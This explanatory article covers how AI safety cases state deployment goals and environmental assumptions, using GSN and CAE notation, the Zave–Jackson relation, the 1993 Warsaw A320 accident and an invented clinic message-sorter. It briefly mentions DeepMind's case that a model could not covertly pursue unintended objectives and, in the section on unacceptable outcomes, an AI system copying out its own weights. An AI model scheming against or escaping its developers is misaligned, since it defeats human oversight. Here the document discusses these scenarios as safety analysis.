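# Stating deployment goals and environmental assumptions in AI safety cases

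## What is a safety case, and where do goals and assumptions appear in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to write them for their models. A developer typically prepares one before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. A reviewer then checks it before it goes to the decision-makers (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

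The most widely used definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The standard requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes this wording, while the ministry's procedure, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), has the shorter ending "in a given environment". Both versions define safety relative to a particular use and environment, which a safety case describes through goals and assumptions. A goal is an outcome in the world that the deployment must bring about or prevent. An assumption is a statement about the environment (users, staff, attackers, networks, other software) that the argument relies on but does not establish.

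The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other sectors mostly relied on rules for product design until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on them. Buhl and colleagues recount that critics thought such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the third issue of the UK defence Standard 00-56, in January 2005, moved away from mandatory processes and towards goals, which suppliers have to justify with explicit arguments. The idea reached AI developers in earnest in 2024, when groups led by Buhl and Clymer proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since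 included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI safety cases mostly cover a finished model at release, whereas older industries maintain a case from first design to decommissioning.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the safety consultancy that devised the CAE notation, gives examples ranging from "System X is adequately safe" during shutdown to "Unit testing is complete". The top-level claim is the one the whole document argues for. Evidence is the material that supports the lowest-level claims, such as test results, analyses, reviews and records. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those claims together support the larger one.

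In an invented example, a clinic receives 400 messages a day from its patients, of which 8 are urgent. An AI system, the sorter, reads each message on arrival and moves the ones it classes as urgent to the top of a nurse's queue, so that the nurse reads them within an hour. The clinic's goal is that at most 1 urgent message in 1,000 waits more than an hour. The clinic receives 2,920 urgent messages a year, so the goal allows just under three late ones. Someone at the clinic drafts the top-level claim "The sorter is safe."

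To support even that sentence, the clinic has to split it into smaller claims, such as that the sorter flags urgent messages and that the nurse reads flagged messages in time. For the first, the clinic might run the sorter on last year's messages, which its nurses have already labelled. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a summary of their method for building and examining such cases, divide the use of evidence like this into two steps. The first step goes from the test results to a "measured claim", that the sorter flagged every urgent message in the archive. The second goes from the measured claim to a "useful claim", that the sorter will flag the urgent messages patients send next year. The second step depends on patients continuing to write roughly as they did, and Bloomfield and Rushby put such conditions in a "side-claim" attached to the step.

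They also propose weighing the evidence with log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], the logarithm of how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true, divided by how probable it is if C is false. Suppose the claim is that the sorter misses 1 urgent message in 10,000, and the only alternative is that it misses 1 in 1,000. If misses are independent, the chance of no misses in 2,920 messages is about 75% at the first rate and about 5% at the second. The clean archive is therefore about fourteen times as likely if the claim is true. Few real cases are this simple, and when Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the method on an actual AI safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they gave only verbal ratings in their main text because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The clinic also can't rely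 on the fourteen-to-one ratio if next year's patients write differently.

### The two notations

Authors can write all this as prose, but long safety arguments are hard to follow that way, and two graphical notations have become common. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) calls the diagrams a visual index into the reasoning and evidence. That description is fair, because most of the case's content is in the documents the diagrams point to.

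Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the 1990s. Its users now maintain it through a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which published the third version of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* in 2021. The core notation has six main symbols.

| Symbol | Shape | What it holds | In the clinic's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The sorter flags urgent messages within a minute of arrival |
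| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way a claim divides into smaller claims | Argue separately about the sorter's step and the nurse's step |
| Solution | Circle | A pointer to a piece of evidence | Report of the test on last year's messages |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes meaning or scope | The clinic's written list of urgent symptoms |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the argument uses without supporting it | A nurse is on duty whenever the clinic accepts messages |
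| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason why a claim or strategy is a suitable one | The two steps cover everything between a message's arrival and its reading |

Solid arrows run downwards from a goal to whatever supports it. Hollow arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications at the side.

In GSN, a "goal" is any claim in the diagram, even the claim that unit testing is complete. In requirements engineering and ordinary speech, a goal is a desired outcome, such as the clinic's goal that urgent messages do not wait. Usually only the boxes near the top of a GSN diagram contain goals in this second sense.

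Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), Adelard's notation, uses only the three elements in its name. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, describes claim trees, which have the same three elements, as a simplified form of GSN. Assumptions are harder to find in this simpler form because the three basic elements include no separate symbol for them. In the version of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby use, an assumption is a marked claim. Neither CAE nor GSN helps with an assumption that nobody thought of, because its absence leaves no visible gap in the diagram. The ministry's guidance warns that reviewers find omissions harder to spot than faults in what is there.

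### Telling an assumption from a context note or a claim

Most statements in a safety case can be classified as context, claims or assumptions by asking two questions. The first is whether the statement could turn out to be false in a way that would damage the argument. If it could not, because it only defines a word or identifies which document applies, it is context. For example, "Urgent means any symptom on the clinic's list" is context because it only records which list the case uses, even if people think the list is a poor one. If the statement could turn out to be false, the second question is whether the case supports it. "The sorter flags urgent messages within a minute" is a claim because the case needs to support it with a test report. "A nurse is on duty whenever the clinic accepts messages" could also be false, and it is an assumption if the case offers no support for it.

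The UK Ministry of Defence wants each claim, assumption and justification to be one unambiguous sentence with a subject and a verb, which a reader can judge true or false. "Nurse staffing" fails that test because it names a topic, which can't turn out to be wrong. Context notes can also hide assumptions. If the clinic files "about 400 messages a day" under context as part of its site description, it has recorded a prediction about patients' behaviour without calling it an assumption.

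A statement can also change category. The clinic's assumption about the nurse becomes a claim with evidence if the clinic attaches a year of duty rotas and a commitment to keep the post filled. Under the ministry's guidance, testing and analysis should replace the assumptions of early drafts as a project matures. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assumptions to remain in the finished case. They require every branch of a completed argument to end in evidence, an assumption, a residual risk (a remaining doubt that someone has examined and accepted) or a reference to another completed case. Their rule is more realistic for the clinic, which cannot prove how patients will write next winter.

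Authors disagree on where assumptions belong in a safety case. The ministry's guidance lists them among the things that can serve as evidence for a claim. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and put assumptions under scope, next to the description of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby include them among the claims. A reader may therefore have to search the whole case to find every assumption, unless its author collects them in a single list.

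### The slots of a top-level claim

The claim "The sorter is safe" is too vague to be useful. A nurse might take it to mean that no urgent message gets lost, and a lawyer that patient records do not leak. The ministry's guidance criticises "System X is acceptably Safe" for the same reason, and recommends adding the operating concept within which the system is safe. Bloomfield and Chozos went further in a short 2020 guide to top-level claims in CAE. Barrett and colleagues used the guide's expectations, which draw on experience in other safety-critical industries, as a checklist for Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. Their headings are the purpose of the case and the decision it supports, the property it claims, the system, the environment (which includes use), and how long the claim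 holds. The defence definition names the application separately, and giving it its own heading makes six.

| Slot | What the author must state | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which parts the case vouches for, and in which version | Sorter version 1.0: the model, its instructions and the software that orders the queue. The nurse and the clinic's network are outside |
| Property | The outcome, and the level at which it counts as acceptable | At most 1 urgent message in 1,000 waits more than an hour |
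| Use | What people do with the system | Ordering patients' written messages for a nurse. The sorter sends no replies |
| Environment | The conditions around the system | One clinic, about 400 messages a day with about 8 urgent, a nurse on duty whenever the clinic accepts messages |
| Period | When the claim starts and what ends it | Twelve months from switch-on, or until anyone changes the sorter |
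| Decision | Who will rely on the case, and for what | The medical director's decision whether to stop reading messages in order of arrival |

The goal goes in the property slot and needs a threshold. DeepMind's case left "severe harm" undefined, so Barrett and colleagues had to define it before they could review the case. They defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A threshold can also be a legal test. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), risks to life must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, a standard that weighs the cost of further protection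 against the risk it would remove.

Where a safety claim applies depends on how and where the system is used. The same defence standard calls for one safety case from the project that buys equipment, and permits its later operators to write another if their circumstances differ. DeepMind's case gave its setting as "internal deployment", but Barrett's team could not tell whether that meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

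The period a safety case covers and the decision it supports are the easiest slots to forget. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around a model, and requires a new case once that allowance runs out. Barrett's team could not establish whether DeepMind's document had supported the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was a piece of research. The difference matters because a release needs far stronger evidence than an exploratory paper. The team had little contact with DeepMind, and Bloomfield co-wrote both the guide and the review, so the review is not an independent test of the checklist, though it does show that a case is harder to assess when a slot is left empty.

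With every slot filled, the clinic's claim reads:

> At most 1 in 1,000 urgent messages will wait more than an hour when the clinic uses sorter version 1.0 to order patients' written messages for a nurse and the clinic matches its written description. This claim applies for twelve months from switch-on, or until anyone changes the sorter. The medical director will use it to decide whether to stop reading messages in order of arrival.

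The sentence is already long, so context notes define "urgent" and "written description". The description needs closer attention because most of it consists of assumptions. One is that a nurse is on duty. No test of the software can guarantee this, and without a nurse, urgent messages will wait however well the sorter works.

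## Why can a system meet its specification and still miss its goal?

Tests of the clinic's sorter show where it puts messages in a queue, while the clinic's goal is about when a nurse reads them. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, worked out how statements of these two kinds fit together in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Their framework comes down to one line:

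> D, S ⊨ R

According to *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the specification S should satisfy the requirement R under the domain assumptions D. This can be written D, S ⊨ R, where ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every possible situation in which D and S are both true.

The framework separates the machine, which a project builds, from the environment. The University of Waterloo's course notes, *Terminology*, define the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. R is an outcome people want in the environment, so it corresponds to the goal in a safety case. Zave, summarising the 1997 paper, calls the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. D describes how the environment behaves, and S describes what the machine must do by itself. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds that S may mention only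 what the machine and the environment share, such as a message's text or its place in the queue.

Leaving rates aside for the moment, the clinic's three statements are:

| Term | The clinic's statement |
|---|---|
| D | A nurse reads every flagged message within 59 minutes of the sorter flagging it |
| S | The sorter flags every urgent message within a minute of its arrival |
| R | A nurse reads every urgent message within an hour of its arrival |

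One minute plus 59 minutes is an hour, so R follows from D and S together. S alone is not enough, because on a day when the sorter works perfectly and no nurse comes in, S is true and R is false. Adding detail to S would not help, because S covers only messages and queues, and R is about a nurse.

A system can also meet its specification in a way that makes the assumption D false. A sorter that flags all 400 messages a day meets S, because S doesn't limit how many of the 392 non-urgent messages it can flag. The nurse then has as many messages to go through as before, and D is no longer true.

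### The Warsaw accident of 1993

The usual example in this literature is the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing by directing engine power forwards. It would be extremely dangerous in the air, so the A320's software blocks it until sensors indicate a landing. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University give the rule as "Reverse thrust is enabled if and only if wheel is turning", on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is on the ground. In the slides' account, the tyres slid on a film of water, so the wheels did not spin and reverse thrust stayed locked. *Gathering Requirements*, a Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, gives a variant in which either fast-turning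 wheels or enough weight on both landing gear legs would have released it. Van Lamsweerde credits the example to Jackson and says only that a wrong assumption about the wheels might have led to the accident.

The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) published online as a transcript, gives a different rule for reverse thrust. The A320 had three braking devices, each with its own condition.

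| Device | What unlocked it | When it worked at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) | Weight compressing both main legs, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots | Fully up 11 seconds after the first wheels touched |
| Reverse thrust | Weight compressing both main legs | Full power after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both legs turning at more than 80% of a reference speed | After about 13 seconds |

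Reverse thrust therefore did not depend on the wheels turning. The failed assumption was that an aircraft on the runway rests on both main legs. The pilots had banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right leg touched first. The aircraft was also flying at just over 150 knots instead of the 130 or so appropriate for its weight, and the wings were still carrying much of the load. The left leg compressed nine seconds after the right leg touched down, and in that time the aircraft covered 755 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. The crew had moved the reverse-thrust levers to full about five seconds before the left leg compressed, but they could not override the lock.

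Aquaplaning did matter for the other two devices, the brakes and the spoilers. Another account on the University of Bielefeld's site says the excess lift left the tyres pressing only lightly on the flooded surface, so they slid and did not reach the speed the brakes needed. The spoilers could deploy if either of two conditions was met, but the same excess speed helped to prevent both, so the alternative condition was not the safeguard it appears to be.

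The corrected facts still fit the relation. S is "reverse thrust is available if and only if both legs are compressed", and D is "both legs are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway". At Warsaw, compressed legs did mean that the aircraft had landed, but landing did not mean that both legs were compressed. The half of D that held is the half that prevents reverse thrust in flight. The aircraft therefore met the requirement in the textbook chapter, which is never to engage reverse thrust in the air. It violated only the requirement in the lecture slides, which is that reverse thrust must also be available on the ground. An author who writes down only the first requirement would find nothing wrong with the software's behaviour.

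The investigators named incorrect decisions and actions by the crew as the cause. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators also listed the design of the braking system and gaps in the operations manual as contributing factors. Warsaw is a clear example of software doing what its designers specified while an assumption was false, but not of software causing an accident by itself.

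### Where the relation fits in safety engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out the traditional process for critical systems such as flight controls in eight steps. The first four build up in layers, and the clinic could follow them like this:

1. It describes the environment: the patients, the nurse, the opening hours and the network.
2. It states the system requirements, meaning the effects the system should have on that environment. Urgent messages should reach a nurse before the others.
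3. It carries out a hazard analysis, which looks for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. In a flu outbreak, the urgent messages alone might take more than an hour to read.
4. It writes safety specifications to deal with each hazard. For example, the system must call in a second nurse when ten flagged messages are waiting.

Bloomfield and Rushby usually call the fourth layer "safety requirements", which is the clearer name. These statements constrain what the system must achieve, so they belong with R in Zave and Jackson's relation. S corresponds to a later step, the system specification, which describes how the system works.

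The remaining steps include validation, which checks whether the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, and verification, which checks whether the finished system meets its specification and those requirements. A new safety measure can create new hazards (nurses might mute an alarm that rings too often), so engineers repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed. They trace all modern aircraft failures to validation, sometimes together with mistakes in the layers beneath it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. They are generalising from long experience, not counting accidents, but the Warsaw accident fits their claim. The record may not carry over to AI.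 Aviation engineers know how to verify conventional software, but nobody can yet do the same for behaviour that a model has learned, so an AI deployment can fail at verification as well as validation.

The Carnegie Mellon chapter divides the possible faults more finely, and most of them would escape a test of the sorter against its specification.

| Where the fault lies | Example at the clinic | Would the test reveal it? |
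|---|---|---|
| Implementation | A bug makes the sorter skip very long messages | Yes, if the test includes long messages |
| Specification | The authors forgot about messages with a photograph and no text | No |
| Assumption | The nurse leaves at four, and the clinic accepts messages until six | No |
| Requirement | The goal allows an hour for chest pain, which needs a response in minutes | No |
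| Fit between them | The specification permits 30 flags an hour, and the assumption is about a nurse who has 20 to read | No |

According to the chapter, engineers focus mostly on the first row, for which they have plenty of tools, although wrong assumptions seem to be the more pressing problem in discussions of safety.

### The relation in probabilities

Entailment either holds or fails, but the clinic's goal allows 1 in 1,000 urgent messages to wait too long. Van Lamsweerde warns that arguments of this kind become much more complicated when a requirement is a rate. A simple bound is still enough to find the clinic's main problem.

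Call it a miss when an urgent message waits more than an hour. Let A be the assumption that the nurse gets to the message in time once the sorter has flagged it. Every miss happens either when A holds or when it does not, so:

> P(miss) = P(miss given A) × P(A) + P(miss given not A) × P(not A)

The clinic may not know what happens when A fails. But no probability exceeds 1, so it can put 1 in place of P(miss given not A):

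> P(miss) ≤ P(miss given A) × P(A) + P(not A)

Suppose the sorter misses 1 urgent message in 2,000 and the nurse is late for 2 in 1,000. The upper bound on late messages is then 0.0005 × 0.998 + 0.002, or about 2.5 per 1,000, compared with a goal of 1 per 1,000. That is up to about seven late messages a year, when the goal allows just under three.

Most of the excess comes from the nurse. Even a perfect sorter would leave the bound at 2 per 1,000, so the clinic can't meet its goal by buying better software. To meet the goal with the current sorter, the nurse can be late for only about 0.5 per 1,000, a quarter of the present rate. Failures of any further assumptions count toward the same 0.5. For example, if the clinic also assumes that its network delivers messages promptly, each message the network delays reduces the number for which the nurse can be late.

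The bound holds even if the sorter's errors and the nurse's delays are not independent. If both happen on the same busy days, some messages suffer from both, so fewer messages are late in total. Independence matters when someone multiplies the small failure probabilities of two protections to estimate how often both fail together. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the A320's two spoiler conditions would have been too optimistic, because one fast landing in heavy rain could defeat both.

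Some assumptions, such as the assumption that patients will write as they did last year, hold or fail for a whole year at a time. If the medical director is 99% sure of this one, P(not A) is 1%, and the bound rises above 10 per 1,000. Even 99% confidence in an assumption can therefore be far too low for a goal of 1 in 1,000. The clinic can lower the bound by finding out what happens when the assumption fails. If the sorter misses 1 in 100 messages written in an unfamiliar style, the director's doubt adds only 1% of 1%, or 0.1 per 1,000. But this figure is an average over both possibilities, and in a year when patients did change how they write, the sorter would miss about 29 urgent messages.

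### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers who build a system from several parts can write the relation as a set of assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract specifies a result that a component must deliver, provided that a stated assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the component can do anything without breaking its contract. If the portal had sent only photographs one day, patients would have been left waiting even though the sorter's supplier had met its contract.

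Somebody else therefore has to make each assumption true. At the clinic, the contracts might be:

| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter's supplier | Messages arrive as typed text, and the list of urgent symptoms does not change | The sorter misses at most 1 urgent message in 2,000 and flags at most 40 messages a day |
| Nurses | The sorter flags at most 40 messages a day, and somebody covers every shift | They are late for at most 0.5 flagged urgent messages in 1,000 |
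| Clinic manager | The budget pays for cover | The portal takes only typed text, the list stays fixed, and somebody covers every shift |

The supplier's limit on flags supports the nurses' assumption, and the manager supports the rest. Only the budget has no guarantor in the table, so the clinic must find one or state that its case depends on the budget. The nurses also can't sign their contract yet, because they are currently late for 2 in 1,000.

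Assumptions about people need particular care because software cannot enforce them. Van Lamsweerde calls them expectations and notes that they may require action, such as written procedures for people to follow. In slides on machine-learning components, NASA (2024) applies the same idea to safety arguments. If a component meets its criteria only when people behave in a certain way, someone must evaluate whether that assumption is valid. This is harder for developers of general-purpose models, who have to pass their assumptions on to customers.

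The Warsaw report shows how a manufacturer's assumption can depend on pilots who lack clear instructions for keeping it true. The braking system worked promptly only if the aircraft settled on both legs soon after touchdown, which depended partly on how fast the pilots landed. Airbus's manual allowed them to add 15 knots when the wind was changing sharply. Lufthansa's allowed 20 and required them to keep the extra speed until just before touchdown. In its comments on the report, Airbus warned against carrying the excess speed all the way to touchdown. Lufthansa's manual also warned that excessive touchdown speed could lengthen the landing roll by about a quarter, but did not explain how to calculate the distance needed.

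### Assumptions that empty a case

A valid argument can still be useless to the medical director, for example because one of its assumptions is false. In van Lamsweerde's main example, a controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the brake comes off although the driver does not want to move. The reasoning from D and S to R is valid, but the assumption is false for a car with air conditioning.

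Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Suppose the clinic's case assumes that a nurse is at the screen all day, and also that its only nurse leaves the screen for an hour at lunch. No day can fit both assumptions, so any claim about all the days that fit them is trivially true. Van Lamsweerde therefore requires the statements in such an argument to be consistent. The clinic can check this by describing one realistic day on which all of its assumptions are true.

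Bennaceur and colleagues use failures to identify which part of the relation needs repair. They varied the pedestrians and the weather in a simulation of an automatic braking system, and it failed to brake properly for some small children, for some people crossing from left to right and in some bad weather. They allow repairs to the specification, the requirement or the stated assumptions. The clinic could have the sorter alert a second nurse after half an hour, accept more late messages, or restrict its safety case to hours with two nurses on duty. Changing the assumptions is the easiest repair to misuse. Excluding fog from a car's assumed conditions makes the argument valid again, but it improves safety only if the car stays off the road in fog.

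An assumption can also make a safety case uninformative by restating its conclusion. "Staff will ensure that no urgent message waits more than an hour" is worded as an assumption about the environment, but it implies R on its own, so the case would be equally valid for a sorter that put messages in random order. A reviewer can detect this by deleting S and checking whether R still follows. The clinic's assumption that a nurse reads flagged messages within 59 minutes passes this test because it doesn't cover urgent messages that the sorter fails to flag.

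The probability bound leads to the same two conclusions. If A is certainly false, P(not A) is 1, and the bound shows only that P(miss) is at most 1. If A is "no urgent message waits more than an hour", P(miss given A) is zero and P(not A) equals P(miss), so the bound reduces to P(miss) ≤ P(miss), which is true of every sorter.

Contracts can contain similar circular reasoning. Suppose the supplier promises at most 40 flags a day as long as the nurses correct the sorter's mistakes every evening, and the nurses promise to correct them as long as there are at most 40 flags a day. Each promise depends on the other, and nothing shows that either condition holds. The clinic can fix this with separate evidence that the sorter will produce at most 40 flags on its first day. The nurses can then correct the mistakes that evening, which meets the supplier's condition for the second day, and the same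 reasoning applies to each day after that.

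## How should the goal of a deployment be stated?

So far the clinic has stated its goal as a limit on the rate of late messages, but it could use at least four other forms. The form it chooses affects what it has to measure and which failures count against its safety case.

| Form of goal | The clinic's sentence | What the clinic has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| List of unacceptable outcomes | No patient comes to lasting harm because an urgent message waited, and no message disappears from the queue | Every way in which those events could happen |
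| Fixed threshold | At most 1 urgent message in 1,000 waits more than an hour | The rate of late messages |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The clinic has taken every further measure against late messages, except those whose cost is grossly out of proportion to their benefit | The cost and effect of each further measure |
| No worse than existing practice | Urgent messages wait no longer with the sorter than they did when the nurse read messages in order of arrival | Waiting times before and after |
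| Benefit as well as harm | Patients get answers sooner, few urgent messages are late, and no group of patients bears the risk without sharing the benefit | Who gains, who loses and by how much |

### Unacceptable outcomes

The claim that an AI system "won't cause a catastrophe" is too abstract to test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method, and the second step replaces this claim with a list of concrete events that must not happen. One such event might be a model's weights leaving the developer's servers. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards.) The developer then keeps dividing each event into more specific ones until an evaluator can check them. Weights could leave because an AI system copies them out or because outsiders steal them. Theft without an AI system's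 help depends only on the thieves' abilities and the developer's security, so Clymer and colleagues treat "no such theft will happen" as a deployment assumption. They still want the developer to justify it, for example by having auditors try to break in.

The clinic could divide "an urgent message goes unread" in the same way. The portal might fail to deliver the message, the sorter might place it too low, or the nurse might close it by accident. A receptionist could read that list and add to it, which is harder to do with a probability. But a list can omit an event without anyone noticing. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts look for ways the system could fail and write them up in a "risk case", which evaluators read alongside the safety case. The outside experts then have a reason to search for missing events, although they can miss them too.

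A bare list also gives no probabilities. Taken literally, "no patient comes to lasting harm" requires a probability of zero, which no evidence can establish. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask only that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment be below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

### Fixed thresholds

Older industries have used numerical limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

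A threshold lets patients see how much harm the clinic is prepared to accept, and object to it, but only if it states what is being measured. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one kind of argument with an invented system whose "risk score" of 0.18 is below its organisation's limit of 0.25. A reader can't tell whether the score refers to deaths, complaints or lost money.

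A single number can also combine harms of very different sizes. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its harm. One death could then count the same as many short delays. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for worse harms, and cite aviation's grid of five severity levels and five probability levels. The clinic could allow 1 late message in 1,000 overall but only 1 in 10,000 for messages about chest pain.

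### As low as reasonably practicable

A clinic with 0.9 late messages per 1,000 meets its threshold and has no further duty to improve, even if a cheap alarm would halve the figure. The rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) adds such a duty. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), names *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) as the key case. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the judgment, under which a mine owner may decline a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the money, time or trouble it takes and the risk it would avert.

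Suppose the clinic can alert a second nurse whenever an urgent message has waited half an hour. The alert costs £3,000 a year and prevents four late messages, or £750 for each, so the clinic would struggle to call the cost grossly disproportionate. It could more easily refuse to pay £60,000 a year for an extra nurse who would prevent one more late message. The rule gives little help with costs in between. HSE (2025) says its guidelines require the disproportion to be gross in every case but do not define "gross", and that the courts have offered little guidance. A patient who reads that the risk is ALARP also doesn't learn how many messages will be late.

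Engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. If a frontier AI model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest using ALARP to avoid this problem. ALARP turns attention to the measures a developer can take, but if the harm really is infinite, no sacrifice is out of proportion to reducing it, and the developer would have to take every possible measure, including not deploying the model. ALARP therefore also needs a finite estimate of the harm.

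### No worse than existing practice

European transport regulation uses a comparative goal, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). Ziosi and colleagues explain that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This goal is easy to defend to people who accept the present arrangement, but it permits more harm the worse that arrangement is. If 50 in 1,000 urgent messages wait more than an hour today, the clinic could have 146 late messages a year and be no worse than before, whereas its fixed threshold allows just under three.

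A goal can combine a fixed threshold with a comparison to the current system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives requirements for a satellite that detects wildfires. The satellite must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, and it must raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month. This combination makes sense if fire crews already cope with 52 false alerts a month but too many fires are missed.

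The baseline should be what people actually do. Habli and colleagues describe how the standard procedure in intensive care requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug by infusion, but in emergencies nurses may have to start without one. A hospital that compared an AI system with the written procedure would be using a baseline that doesn't match actual practice.

AI developers compare a new model's risk with several baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, where total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline moves. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk can more than double after eight releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls using moving baselines a slippery slope, particularly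 for models whose weights anyone can download.

Another problem arises when companies judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing this. Anthropic's let it consider weaker safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already described how such reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

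The same paper recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and expert advice to estimate the risk that would exist without language models, then estimates how much the models add. It makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier rate to compare with.

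### A comparison without right answers

Lee and colleagues recommend a comparison when there is no ground truth, meaning no independent record of the right answers. Their case study is a pilot in government purchasing. Normally, two people score each supplier's bid separately, then settle their differences by discussion or through a third person. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two, with the bid and the scoring criteria in its prompt. The team did not train it on past decisions because that training would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

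The goal was for the new process to be at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a human reviewer with GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues report the difference as a "marginal risk" of −0.2% and conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. On 200 bids, 0.2% is less than half a bid, so the AI pair could easily be somewhat worse than the human pair. The study also set a 5% limit on inconsistency, which is looser than the baseline, so a pair that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would pass despite disagreeing more than one and a half times as often as two people. A "no worse" goal needs a limit on the difference between the two rates, which the paper's general method calls for. The paper also defines risk across nine dimensions,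 including privacy, security and cost, but it compares rates only for inconsistency.

### Benefit as well as harm

None of the forms so far covers whether the deployment does any good. Habli and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, include benefit in their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Their top-level claim is that everyone the system affects should have an equitable share of its benefits, its remaining risks and the limits it places on their autonomy. The developer must show, for example, that no group bears risk without benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The developer must also justify any trade-off between conflicting values.

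At the clinic, this form would reveal a problem that an average can hide. Suppose 146 of the year's 2,920 urgent messages are not in English, and both of the year's late messages are among them. The overall rate is 0.7 per 1,000, which meets the goal, but the rate for the messages not in English is about 14 per 1,000.

"Equitable" is much harder to test than a rate. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for translating ethical principles into concrete requirements. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under high uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify. A large benefit to many patients might also be used to excuse serious harm to a few. The clinic can avoid this by keeping its limit on late messages and stating the benefit as a separate goal.

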